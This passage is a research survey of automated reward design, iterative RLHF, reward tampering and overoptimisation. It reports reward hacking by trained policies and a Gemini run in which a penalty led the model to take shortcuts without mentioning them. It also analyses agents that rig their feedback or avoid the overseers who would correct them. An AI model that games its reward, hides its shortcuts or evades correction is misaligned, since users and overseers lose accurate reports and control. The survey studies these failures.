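| Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The conduct limits covered time in contact with other cars and time off the track. When a language model's comments replaced human ones, the agents' results tended to diverge over the rounds, and most final agents broke the limits. Both versions used the same judge, so its agreement with people on three quarters of pairs was not enough to prevent this. But the language model's comments may have caused the failure, since only the comments differed between the versions.

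The final test was itself a proxy for sportsmanship. The researchers added time off the track to the test after they saw agents gain an advantage through illegal shortcuts. A search that used collision time alone would not have rejected an agent for cutting corners. The researchers also set both limits at the worst values among five GT Sophy agents, which favours GT Sophy in the comparison.

### Training the model that writes the rewards

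In Eureka and the Gran Turismo system, the language model that writes the rewards gets new prompts but does not itself learn from the results. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train this model, which they call the proposer. Their method, DERL, sets aside a fifth of the training tasks for validation. The inner loop trains a policy on each proposed reward, and the policy's success rate on the validation tasks becomes the proposer's own reward. The proposer's parameters ψ then move in the direction

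average of v(φ) × ∇ log π_ψ(φ),

where φ is a proposed reward, v(φ) is the resulting validation score and π_ψ(φ) is the probability that the proposer writes φ. In practice, DERL compares each score with the average for its batch. If four rewards lead to success rates of 50%, 60%, 60% and 70%, the proposer becomes more likely to write the fourth and less likely to write the first. The update uses only the scores, so unlike a hypergradient it does not require derivatives of the trained policy.

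The proposer uses arithmetic to combine a few ready-made checks. For mathematics problems, the four checks are whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the requested box, whether the solution has numbered steps, and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. A model could pass the last check by listing many answers. A model trained on the plain average of all four checks got 54.9% of a standard set of mathematics problems correct, compared with 59.1% for one trained on correctness alone and 60.5% for one trained on the reward that DERL found. The outer loop could overcome the unhelpful checks because it scored rewards only on correct final answers.

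For a user who wants correct answers, this score is close to U on problems like those in the validation set. It does not measure η, the change in a policy's value between test and use. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of DERL on text-based household and science tasks. One version finds a single reward, and the other finds a new reward for each stage of training. The familiar tasks below are of types used in training, and the new ones are of types left out.

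| Success rate | One reward | New reward for each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Household, familiar | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| Household, new | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Science, familiar | 47.7% | 98.2% |
| Science, new | 30.1% | 31.3% |

On the science tasks, changing the reward during training doubled success on familiar task types but added only about one point on new ones. On the household tasks, it made almost no difference on familiar types but added 11 points on new ones. Success on familiar types was therefore a poor guide to how the versions with and without a changing reward compared on new ones. Both versions did better on new types than the other methods in the comparison, so the search was still useful there.

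### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

These systems use different tasks, models and training budgets, so their published results are hard to compare. The Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced in October 2026, implements 14 methods in a shared framework. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks:

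- Eureka keeps the single best reward from each round.
- REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and combines members of the same group.
- RF-Agent arranges past rewards in a tree and decides which branch to extend.
- R* swaps terms between rewards and refits their weights.
- CARD revises one reward at a time.
- RDA asks a vision-language model to rate how fully each policy completes the task.

Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. The first four methods selected rewards by task success on one group of tasks and by the reference reward on the rest. The reference reward comes with the environment, and Claude Opus 5 had no access to it.

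REvolve did best on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods consistently outperformed another. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of a policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, and not simply the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
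- using task success as the score that ranks rewards;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

The third choice suggests that a better outer score leads to better policies. But the benchmark measures many of these policies by task success, so selecting for task success should raise the result.

The researchers then built a method called ERA-U by adding five choices to RDA. It selects rewards using a vision-language model's ratings, without using the benchmark score, yet it outperformed most of the methods that do use that score. The benchmark score still influenced ERA-U indirectly, because the researchers had compared 24 versions of the method by their task success on four tasks. ERA-U also ranked highly on the tasks they had not used in development, so it had not merely been fitted to those four.

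BIRD also provides evidence for judging rewards by behaviour. It measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, on a scale where 0 means the two have the same optimal policies and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten object-handling tasks, most methods started at about 0.2, and the distance rose slightly over five rounds. Being closer to the reference reward did not predict a higher score. Ma and colleagues likewise found only a weak relationship between how closely a reward resembled GT Sophy's and how well its agent raced. Rejecting rewards because they differed from the reference would have discarded useful ones.

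### What people saw in the videos

Two of the BIRD researchers checked whether high scores meant good behaviour by rating 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the clips for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and most of them also for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own score for each clip. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores rank the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last two columns use a scale from 0 to 1.

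| Group of tasks | Clips | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm handles objects | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo: simple bodies move or balance | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax: a robot cares for a patient | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

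The two lowest correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, people rated the robot higher than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often could not tell whether the tool was touching the right place. The simulator records contact directly, so the score may have been more accurate than the people on these clips. On HumanoidBench, the score was higher than people's ratings because it rewards upright forward movement that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

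A search can still be worthwhile when the correlation is weak. If scores and ratings followed a joint bell curve with these correlations, the policy with the best score out of 40 would have a human rating about 1.7 standard deviations above average on Meta-World and 0.6 above on HumanoidBench. This assumes the relationship also holds among the highest scores, which are the ones a search selects.

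On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Several flailed as they moved. To check whether the reward was at fault, and not just the training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

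Strange behaviour is not always bad for the user. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move in 2016 that shocked players and led some to suspect an operator's error. The move helped AlphaGo win, but raters who scored moves for naturalness would have marked it down. Similarly, a user who only needs a humanoid robot to cross a room might not care how it moves, though a robot that rocks in place would not meet that need.

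In Assistax, a robot trained to scratch an itch earned a high reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. This would cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they were not enough to prevent it. The same behaviour scored low on a second Assistax reward, which represents human preferences, so an outer loop that used both rewards could have caught it.

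Using a model as the judge does not remove these errors. Across all tasks, the human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the score was low, medium or high. Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close for low-scoring policies, but differed by about 0.42 for high-scoring ones. A search that relies on such a judge gets its least accurate ratings when choosing among its best policies. In some clips, the camera angle hid the relevant part of the task, but the model scored them anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they looked at the clips.

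The study was small, and both raters were authors who knew its purpose. Only 24 clips had completion ratings from both raters, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For naturalness, the correlation was 0.54 across 17 clips. HumanoidBench contributed just two tasks, and the interval for Assistax extends down to zero. The difference between the object-handling tasks and HumanoidBench is fairly clear, but the exact correlations could change with other raters or tasks.

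### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

On HumanoidBench, the score was already a poor guide to walking before the search began. A measure can also start out informative and become less so when it is used in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

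An outer loop that scored rewards by counting the shortcuts the model openly discussed would have recorded a large improvement and kept the penalty, but part of that improvement would have come from the model writing less about what it was doing. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The same measure could have passed a study like BIRD's if researchers had compared it with human judgements before the penalty took effect, because the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts then. To find out whether a score is safe to use in a search, researchers must also check it on policies already trained towards a high score.

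### Where people can check the score

People can check a score most easily when the result is visible and they agree on what counts as success. They can see whether a robot arm has pressed a button or opened a drawer, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem if the correct answer is known. The outer score has its best record so far on these kinds of task. Even so, a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning, and success in training may not carry over to new kinds of task.

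For tasks such as scratching an itch, people need measurements as well as video. A gauge showing the force on the patient's arm would let them correct both a score that ignores pain and their own mistaken impressions. Sportsmanship and natural movement are harder because even informed people disagree about them. A single score for these qualities has to represent either one person's view or an average that may suit nobody.

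BIRD cannot show how well the score matches people's judgements as the outer search gets stronger, because its researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores. A direct test would run the same search with, say, 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 candidate rewards. At each size, the experimenters would take the highest-scoring policy and another chosen at random from the same batch. People who played no part in the search would then compare the two without knowing their scores, using video from several angles and readings of force and speed. The experimenters would not feed these judgements back into the search, because that would turn them into another target.

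If people preferred the selected policies more and more as the search grew, the score would be tracking their goal over that range. If their ratings rose and then fell while the score kept rising, the sceptics would be right about that task. If their ratings stayed flat, the extra search would have done neither good nor harm. The result could differ between tasks, so the test should include tasks where BIRD found close agreement and tasks where it did not.

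The amount of computation is manageable. Each of BIRD's searches on HumanoidBench took about 24 GPU-hours for 40 policies, so 1,000 policies would take about 600 GPU-hours. Human judgements will probably be harder to get. Each clip would need several raters, and for the care tasks they should include patients and carers, who know how hard a robot can press before it hurts.

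## Does fresh feedback correct the reward or entrench its errors?

People's judgements can test the score cleanly if they are kept out of the search, but most designers would rather use them to improve the reward. Iterative RLHF does this after every round of training, in the hope that regular feedback on the current policy's outputs will soon correct any errors.

This argument is a good one when people can see the errors. A behaviour that the reward overrates may at first be too rare for testers to notice, but once the policy has learned to exploit the error, the behaviour appears in every run and the first person to look will mark it down. PBRR, the reward-repair method, relies on this.

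But a label provides information only about the output that someone judged. The policy's next outputs also depend on how the reward model scores outputs that nobody has judged yet.

### A reward model that is right about what it sees

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can settle on the wrong behaviour. A cleaning robot chooses how hard to scrub, y. Scrubbing is worth 4y − y² to the user, so the best setting is 2, and anything harder starts to damage the floor. The reward model can only multiply y by a fitted weight w, so it cannot represent a peak. A penalty of y²/8 discourages the robot from moving far from its original setting of 0.

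The robot starts by scrubbing gently. Scrubbing is worthwhile according to the labels, so w is positive and the robot scrubs harder. It passes 2 and stops at 3.2, where the user gets 2.56 instead of the best possible 4. The refitted weight there is 0.8, which predicts the user's 2.56 exactly (0.8 × 3.2). The robot's best setting under that weight is also 3.2, so it stays there, and further labels don't change the model because it already predicts them perfectly. But the model is wrong about the direction of improvement, since it implies that, apart from the penalty, the robot should scrub harder when it should ease off.

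Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call this kind of failure alignment collapse. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and refitting the reward model to the resulting outputs reinforces its errors. They also describe a second failure, in which the reward model corrects an overestimate only after the policy has moved on to outputs it has not learned to rate.

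### The parameter-steering term

Gauthier and colleagues trace the failure to a missing term in the policy's update. They make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, the reverse of the order in PARL. The policy chooses its parameters θ, and the reward model responds with the parameters φ that best fit the labels on that policy's outputs:

choose θ to maximise F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),
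where φ*(θ) minimises the reward model's loss L(θ, φ).

J is the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty. The chain rule splits the gradient of F in two:

dF/dθ = J_θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ J_φ.

J_θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other part is the parameter-steering term, which accounts for the effect of the policy's outputs on the next reward model. The argument behind the hypergradient gives

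dφ*/dθ = −L_φφ⁻¹ L_φθ.

For the robot stuck at 3.2, the policy gradient is w − y/4 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so ordinary training stops. The refitted weight is 4 − y, which falls by 1 for each extra unit of scrubbing, and each unit of weight adds 3.2 to the reward. The steering term is therefore −3.2, which pushes the robot to scrub less. A robot that followed both the policy gradient and the steering term would settle at 1.78, where the user gets 3.95. The penalty causes the small remaining loss.

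In larger models, influence functions make the steering term easier to interpret. An influence function measures how the fitted parameters would move if one output counted slightly more in the training data. For an output y to a prompt x, it is

I(x, y) = −L_φφ⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that output).

Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient amounts to ordinary policy training on a different reward:

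effective reward = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y),

where ḡ is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's outputs. The added part measures how much the policy's average reward would change if the reward model saw more outputs like this one. If the model overrates an output, more labels on it will usually bring rewards down, so its effective reward is lower than the model's rating.

### Restoring the missing term

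Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds the steering term back to the policy's objective, with an adjustable weight. To avoid the inverse Hessian, a "relaxed" version considers only how training on an output changes that output's own reward. With numerical labels and squared error, the correction becomes

−(r − U) × (squared size of the reward's gradient).

This correction lowers the score of overrated outputs and raises the score of underrated ones, but it requires the true value U, which a designer does not have. A "lookahead" version estimates the correction from two successive reward models. If an output's rating drops from 8 to 7 after an update, the method treats the drop as a sign that the model was overrating the output.

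#### The ten-dimensional simulation

In the first experiment, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space. The true utility had a sharp peak of height 10, and the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model trained on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Standard training moved towards the peak at first and then drifted away. Relaxed FPO, which used the true utility, ended close to the peak.

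The researchers then tried simpler fixes with standard training. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Enlarging the memory from one sample to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample did, even with the small network. These results suggest that a designer should try a larger reward model and keep the old labels before adding foresight. Discarding labels is risky because a policy can return to a trick once the examples that exposed it are gone.

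The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during training in the simulation, and it failed at every one. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the inverse-Hessian version (average cosine similarity 0.956). This supports the approximation, but the inverse-Hessian formula may itself mispredict how the model will change when the assumption fails.

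#### The language-model pipeline

The second experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight answers to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Standard RLHF used the reward model's rating as the score, while FPO added its correction to that rating. Training updated only the final layer of the reward model. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the oracle, supplied the preferences that people would normally give.

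Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO (uses the oracle) against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO (no oracle in the correction) against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
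| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The lookahead result matters most for practice, but the evidence for it is weak. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the reported one-sided p-value of 0.029 becomes 0.057 in a two-sided test. All the models came from a single training seed. The estimate itself was fairly good. It matched the oracle on the direction of the reward model's error for 93% of candidate answers.

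The larger gain with oracle access is also hard to interpret. The oracle scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the text, which is a poor proxy for what people want. The policy started as the same model as the oracle, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods, which favours caution, and relaxed FPO sometimes declined to answer. It gave no figure for the share of the brain people use, and it failed to name the United Arab Emirates when given an easy description of the country.

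### When foresight corrects the reward

Foresight fixed the scrubbing robot, but the leader's objective is for the policy to earn a high reward from whatever model the refitting produces, whether or not that model is accurate.

In one simple case, a policy that maximises its average reward after refitting also maximises the average label. This happens when the reward model includes an adjustable constant and is fitted to numerical labels by least squares, without regularisation. If its predictions for the policy's outputs were too high or too low on average, changing the constant would improve the fit, so after fitting, the average prediction must equal the average label. This holds even if the rest of the model is very crude. If the labels equal U, the policy therefore maximises what the user wants.

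Without the constant, foresight can harm the user. Suppose the reward model multiplies a single feature by a fitted weight. Cleaning has a feature value of 2 and is worth 1 to the user, while making a mess has a feature value of −1 and is worth −5. If the robot always cleans, the fitted weight is 0.5 and its average reward is 1. If it instead makes a mess 18% of the time, the low labels for those messes raise the weight to 0.73. The robot's average reward rises to 1.07, while the average value to the user falls from 1 to −0.08.

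A foresighted robot would occasionally make a mess so that the model overrated its cleaning, whereas an ordinary robot, which takes the weight as given, would always clean. Relaxed FPO would also avoid making a mess for this purpose, because it ignores how an output affects the rewards of other outputs and would penalise the mess as overrated.

Ordinary RLHF cannot rely on the constant, because comparisons do not determine it. So whether foresight helps depends on the reward model and on which outputs people compare.

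Even in the favourable case, fresh feedback only ties the policy to the labels. If people rate a floor with a rug over the dirt as clean, a foresighted policy will cover the dirt, and the refitted reward will still favour doing so. Gauthier and colleagues assume a fixed preference for each pair of answers, so their policy can choose which answers people judge but cannot change how people judge them. A robot that shows its inspector the cleanest room first may be able to influence both what the inspector judges and how the inspector judges it.

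### Learners that can choose their own reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a reward while they are still learning what it is. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as its reward. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses the higher reward by asking its mother.

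They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function it ends up with. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the expectation, so the process is unriggable. A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the world and the agent's actions can only reveal it. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree.

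A chess example shows why the stronger condition matters. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play, and the agent is supposed to want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance of getting each reward is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

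Rigging can make an agent accept a result that is worse by every reward it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child then follows. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has some relabelling of the possible rewards under which the best policy likewise gives up reward with certainty.

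An agent may also avoid feedback. In a small grid version of the example, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it gives each career half weight until it asks. It goes straight to the money without asking, for a nominal return of 4.9, but its return is −0.1 under the reward its parents would have given. Similarly, a robot that expects an inspector to correct a generous reward has a reason to stay out of sight.

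According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and iterative RLHF is such a process. Its standard update offers some protection because it gives an output no credit for changing the next reward model, but the same short-sightedness left the scrubbing robot stuck at 3.2. The protection also weakens when a single training run is long enough to include people's reactions, because ordinary training then rewards any behaviour that makes those reactions more favourable.

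### Which reward the agent uses to judge the future

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse what they call reward tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. One form is feedback tampering, where the agent interferes with the information that trains the reward function. They find that the effect of foresight depends on which reward the agent uses to judge the future.

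Their example is a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds.

| Agent | How it judges future states | What it does |
|---|---|---|
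| Standard | By whatever reward function applies at the time | Makes both rewards +1 and collects everything |
| Current reward, foresees changes | By today's function, knowing that its later actions will follow a later one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignores changes | By today's function, as if today's function would also guide its later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
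| Direct learner | By the user's unknown goal, with feedback as evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent entrenches an error because it foresees the correction. Its current reward function assigns a low value to a future spent collecting diamonds, so it protects that faulty function. The third agent has no such reason to protect its reward function, but it doesn't seek corrections either. The exact leader's objective in FPO resembles the standard agent's, because it judges outputs by the reward model that will exist after refitting. In FPO's experiments, the policy had no equivalent of the tiles. It could affect the reward model only through outputs that a fixed oracle then judged.

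Everitt and colleagues give conditions for each safe result. The third agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if that function cannot directly affect the world and rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first condition can fail if, for instance, other agents can read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate. The direct learner has an incentive to influence feedback only to make it more informative, provided that feedback does not directly affect the world or the rewards and that the goal reveals nothing else about how the world will change. This is generally a good incentive, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user forcefully.

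The direct learner also needs a model of how feedback relates to the goal. It cannot learn this model from data because it never observes the true reward, so the designer has to supply it. If the designer's model treats manipulated feedback as honest, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion. Counterfactual learning does not need this model, but the agent must be able to predict what the user would have done under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore a correction that the user makes only because of something the agent did.

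Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of the designs. The agent would learn about the goal in a way it cannot influence, and would ignore possible changes to the learning process. If that process started to go wrong, people could replace it without giving the agent a reason to resist.

### Looking for errors where models disagree

Even if the policy has no incentive to tamper, people can label only a small share of its outputs. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) look for comparisons worth labelling. They train five preference models on separate sets of prompts and measure the variance of the models' predictions. The variance is 0.128 if the models put the chance that people prefer the first answer at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and zero if all five put it at 0.95.

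They tested this signal on 37,614 new comparisons, with another language model as the oracle. The models' average prediction matched the oracle 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a moderately useful warning. A randomly chosen error has higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time.

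Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to produce such comparisons. The leader writes an answer that should leave little room for disagreement. The follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five models disagree as much as possible. KL penalties keep both close to their starting points. Training the leader as well as the follower seems to keep the follower's answers sensible. On a separate test of instruction-following, the follower trained this way satisfied every requirement in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed leader.

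The choice of signal matters because the follower will exploit it. On the fixed set of comparisons, an average prediction close to 50% was a better sign of error than variance. But a follower could always get exactly 50% by copying the leader's answer, which would be uninformative. The researchers chose variance, which is zero for identical answers, so copying does not work against it.

The results were measured against a threshold that only 10% of the untrained models' pairs exceeded. After training, 33.7% of pairs exceeded it. In a smaller sample with oracle labels, 9.6% of the trained models' pairs both exceeded the threshold and exposed an error, compared with 4.4% for the untrained models.

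This does not mean that training saves human labels. The preference models were wrong on 34.3% of all the untrained models' pairs but only 19.4% of the trained models' pairs. Above the threshold, they were wrong on 29.7% of the trained models' pairs, while the figures imply roughly 44% for the untrained models' pairs. If generating text costs much less than labelling it, a designer would find more errors per label by generating many pairs with untrained models and sending people only those with high disagreement. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether labelling the pairs they found and refitting the preference models on them would make those models more reliable.

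Disagreement between models does not reveal a mistake they all share. If the people who labelled the training data never looked under the rug, all five models may confidently score the covered floor higher. The variance is then zero, so a search for disagreement misses the comparison that needs a label. The five models in this study also started from the same language model and learned from the same oracle, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Even in the tenth of cases where they disagreed least, they were wrong about 8% of the time.

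A designer can catch some of these errors by reserving part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen comparisons, including ones on which the models agree. In the rug example, the labellers would also have to look under the rug.

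## How hard can the policy be optimised before the true goal suffers?

Labels won't reveal all of a reward's errors, so designers also limit how far the inner loop optimises the policy. They can stop training early, penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, or cap the reward. Goldilocks' Law, from Marklund and colleagues, shows that a little optimisation of a poor proxy can help, but it doesn't specify how much would be harmful.

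### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pressure grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons that trained smaller proxy models, and policies then maximised the proxies. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, the gold reward followed

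R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL.

KL is the divergence from the starting policy, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), and a and b are fitted constants. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 6.25 and returns to its starting value at a KL of 25. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula and used much more KL for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

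The most detailed recent measurement is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. M and √M fitted much worse, but log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

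They also prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward in a simplified model where the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL budget, M is the number of labelled comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The budget should grow with log(pM), because a small K limits how far the policy can move and a small M limits how much it can learn from the labels. Doubling the labels supports only about 0.7 more nats. With p = 1, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by less than 3%.

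In this model, if the proxy rates each answer at its expected true reward given the labels, more optimisation brings smaller and smaller gains but does not lower the true reward. The model assumes that the labels reflect what the user wants, so it covers errors from too little data but not errors that the labellers share.

Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar curve from reinforcement learning, with rewards based on lists of criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The reward on the training questions did not reveal either decline, averaging 98% for medicine and 95% for science over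 those later steps. Part of the fall may come from poor generalisation, because the test questions differed from the training questions.

### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why further optimisation can start to harm the true goal. As in the proof about unhackable rewards, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is a direction. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state.

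Suppose a robot can make up to 10 room visits a day. The proxy reward is 3 for a kitchen visit and 1 for a hall visit, but the user values them at 1 and 3. Training changes the robot's policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage | Kitchen visits | Hall visits | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Reaches the limit of 10 visits | 6.5 | 3.5 | 23 | 17 |
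| Highest proxy | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the robot can visit both rooms more often, and both returns rise. After it reaches the limit, it can raise the proxy only by swapping hall visits for kitchen visits, and the user loses 2 with each swap. The true reward can start to fall whenever training reaches a face of the polytope and has to change direction. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely this is. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing any part of a reward that cannot affect how policies rank.

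### A rule for stopping early

The same picture gives a stopping rule. Suppose a training step moves the visit counts a distance v, at an angle a to the proxy's direction. It raises the proxy return by

g = v × |R₁| × cos a,

where |R₁| is the length of the proxy vector. If the true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, the angle between the step and the true reward is at most a + θ. The step can lower the true return only if this exceeds 90°, which happens when cos a < sin θ. The designer should therefore stop before the first step for which

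g / v < |R₁| × sin θ.

Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement gets too small. On a path of steepest ascent, this gain never rises again once it has fallen, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy at this stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any on the path.

In the example, |R₁| is 3.16 and the angle between the rewards is 53°, so the threshold is 2.53. The gain per unit of movement is 3.16 until the robot reaches the limit and 1.41 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the limit, where U is 17.

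To apply the rule, a designer needs the policy's visit counts and an upper bound on θ. If the designer wrongly believed that θ was at most 25°, the threshold would be 1.34, and training would continue until U had fallen to 10. A bound that is too large is safe but stops training earlier than necessary. Even the correct bound can stop training too early for a particular user, because it also allows for users with other goals. A user who cared only about the kitchen would get 6.5 visits when 10 were available.

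The researchers tested the early-stopping rule on random pairs of rewards in small simulated environments. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four fifths of runs, training to the end did no harm, so stopping early could only lose reward. Real proxies are not random, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often they fail.

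### What a KL penalty restricts

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base model on average. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer its base-model probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty. SAIL uses the same formula.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Suppose the model also gives a worthless answer 0.1% of the time, which reduces the slanted answer's share to 89.9%, and the proxy rates this worthless answer at 4.

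| β | Slanted | Neutral | Worthless | Average proxy reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 3.92 | 0.07 |

A strong penalty keeps the worthless answer rare, but it also preserves the base model's slant. Weakening the penalty reduces the slant at first, until the policy mostly gives the worthless answer. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping in their training runs and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

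### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed (huge errors are rare, but not exponentially rare). Suppose the base model gives a worthless answer with probability one in a million, and the proxy overrates it by 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains 10 in average proxy reward at a KL of 0.08. If another answer has probability 10⁻¹² and is overrated by a million, the policy can gain the same 10 by giving that answer once in 100,000 attempts, at a KL of only 0.00015.

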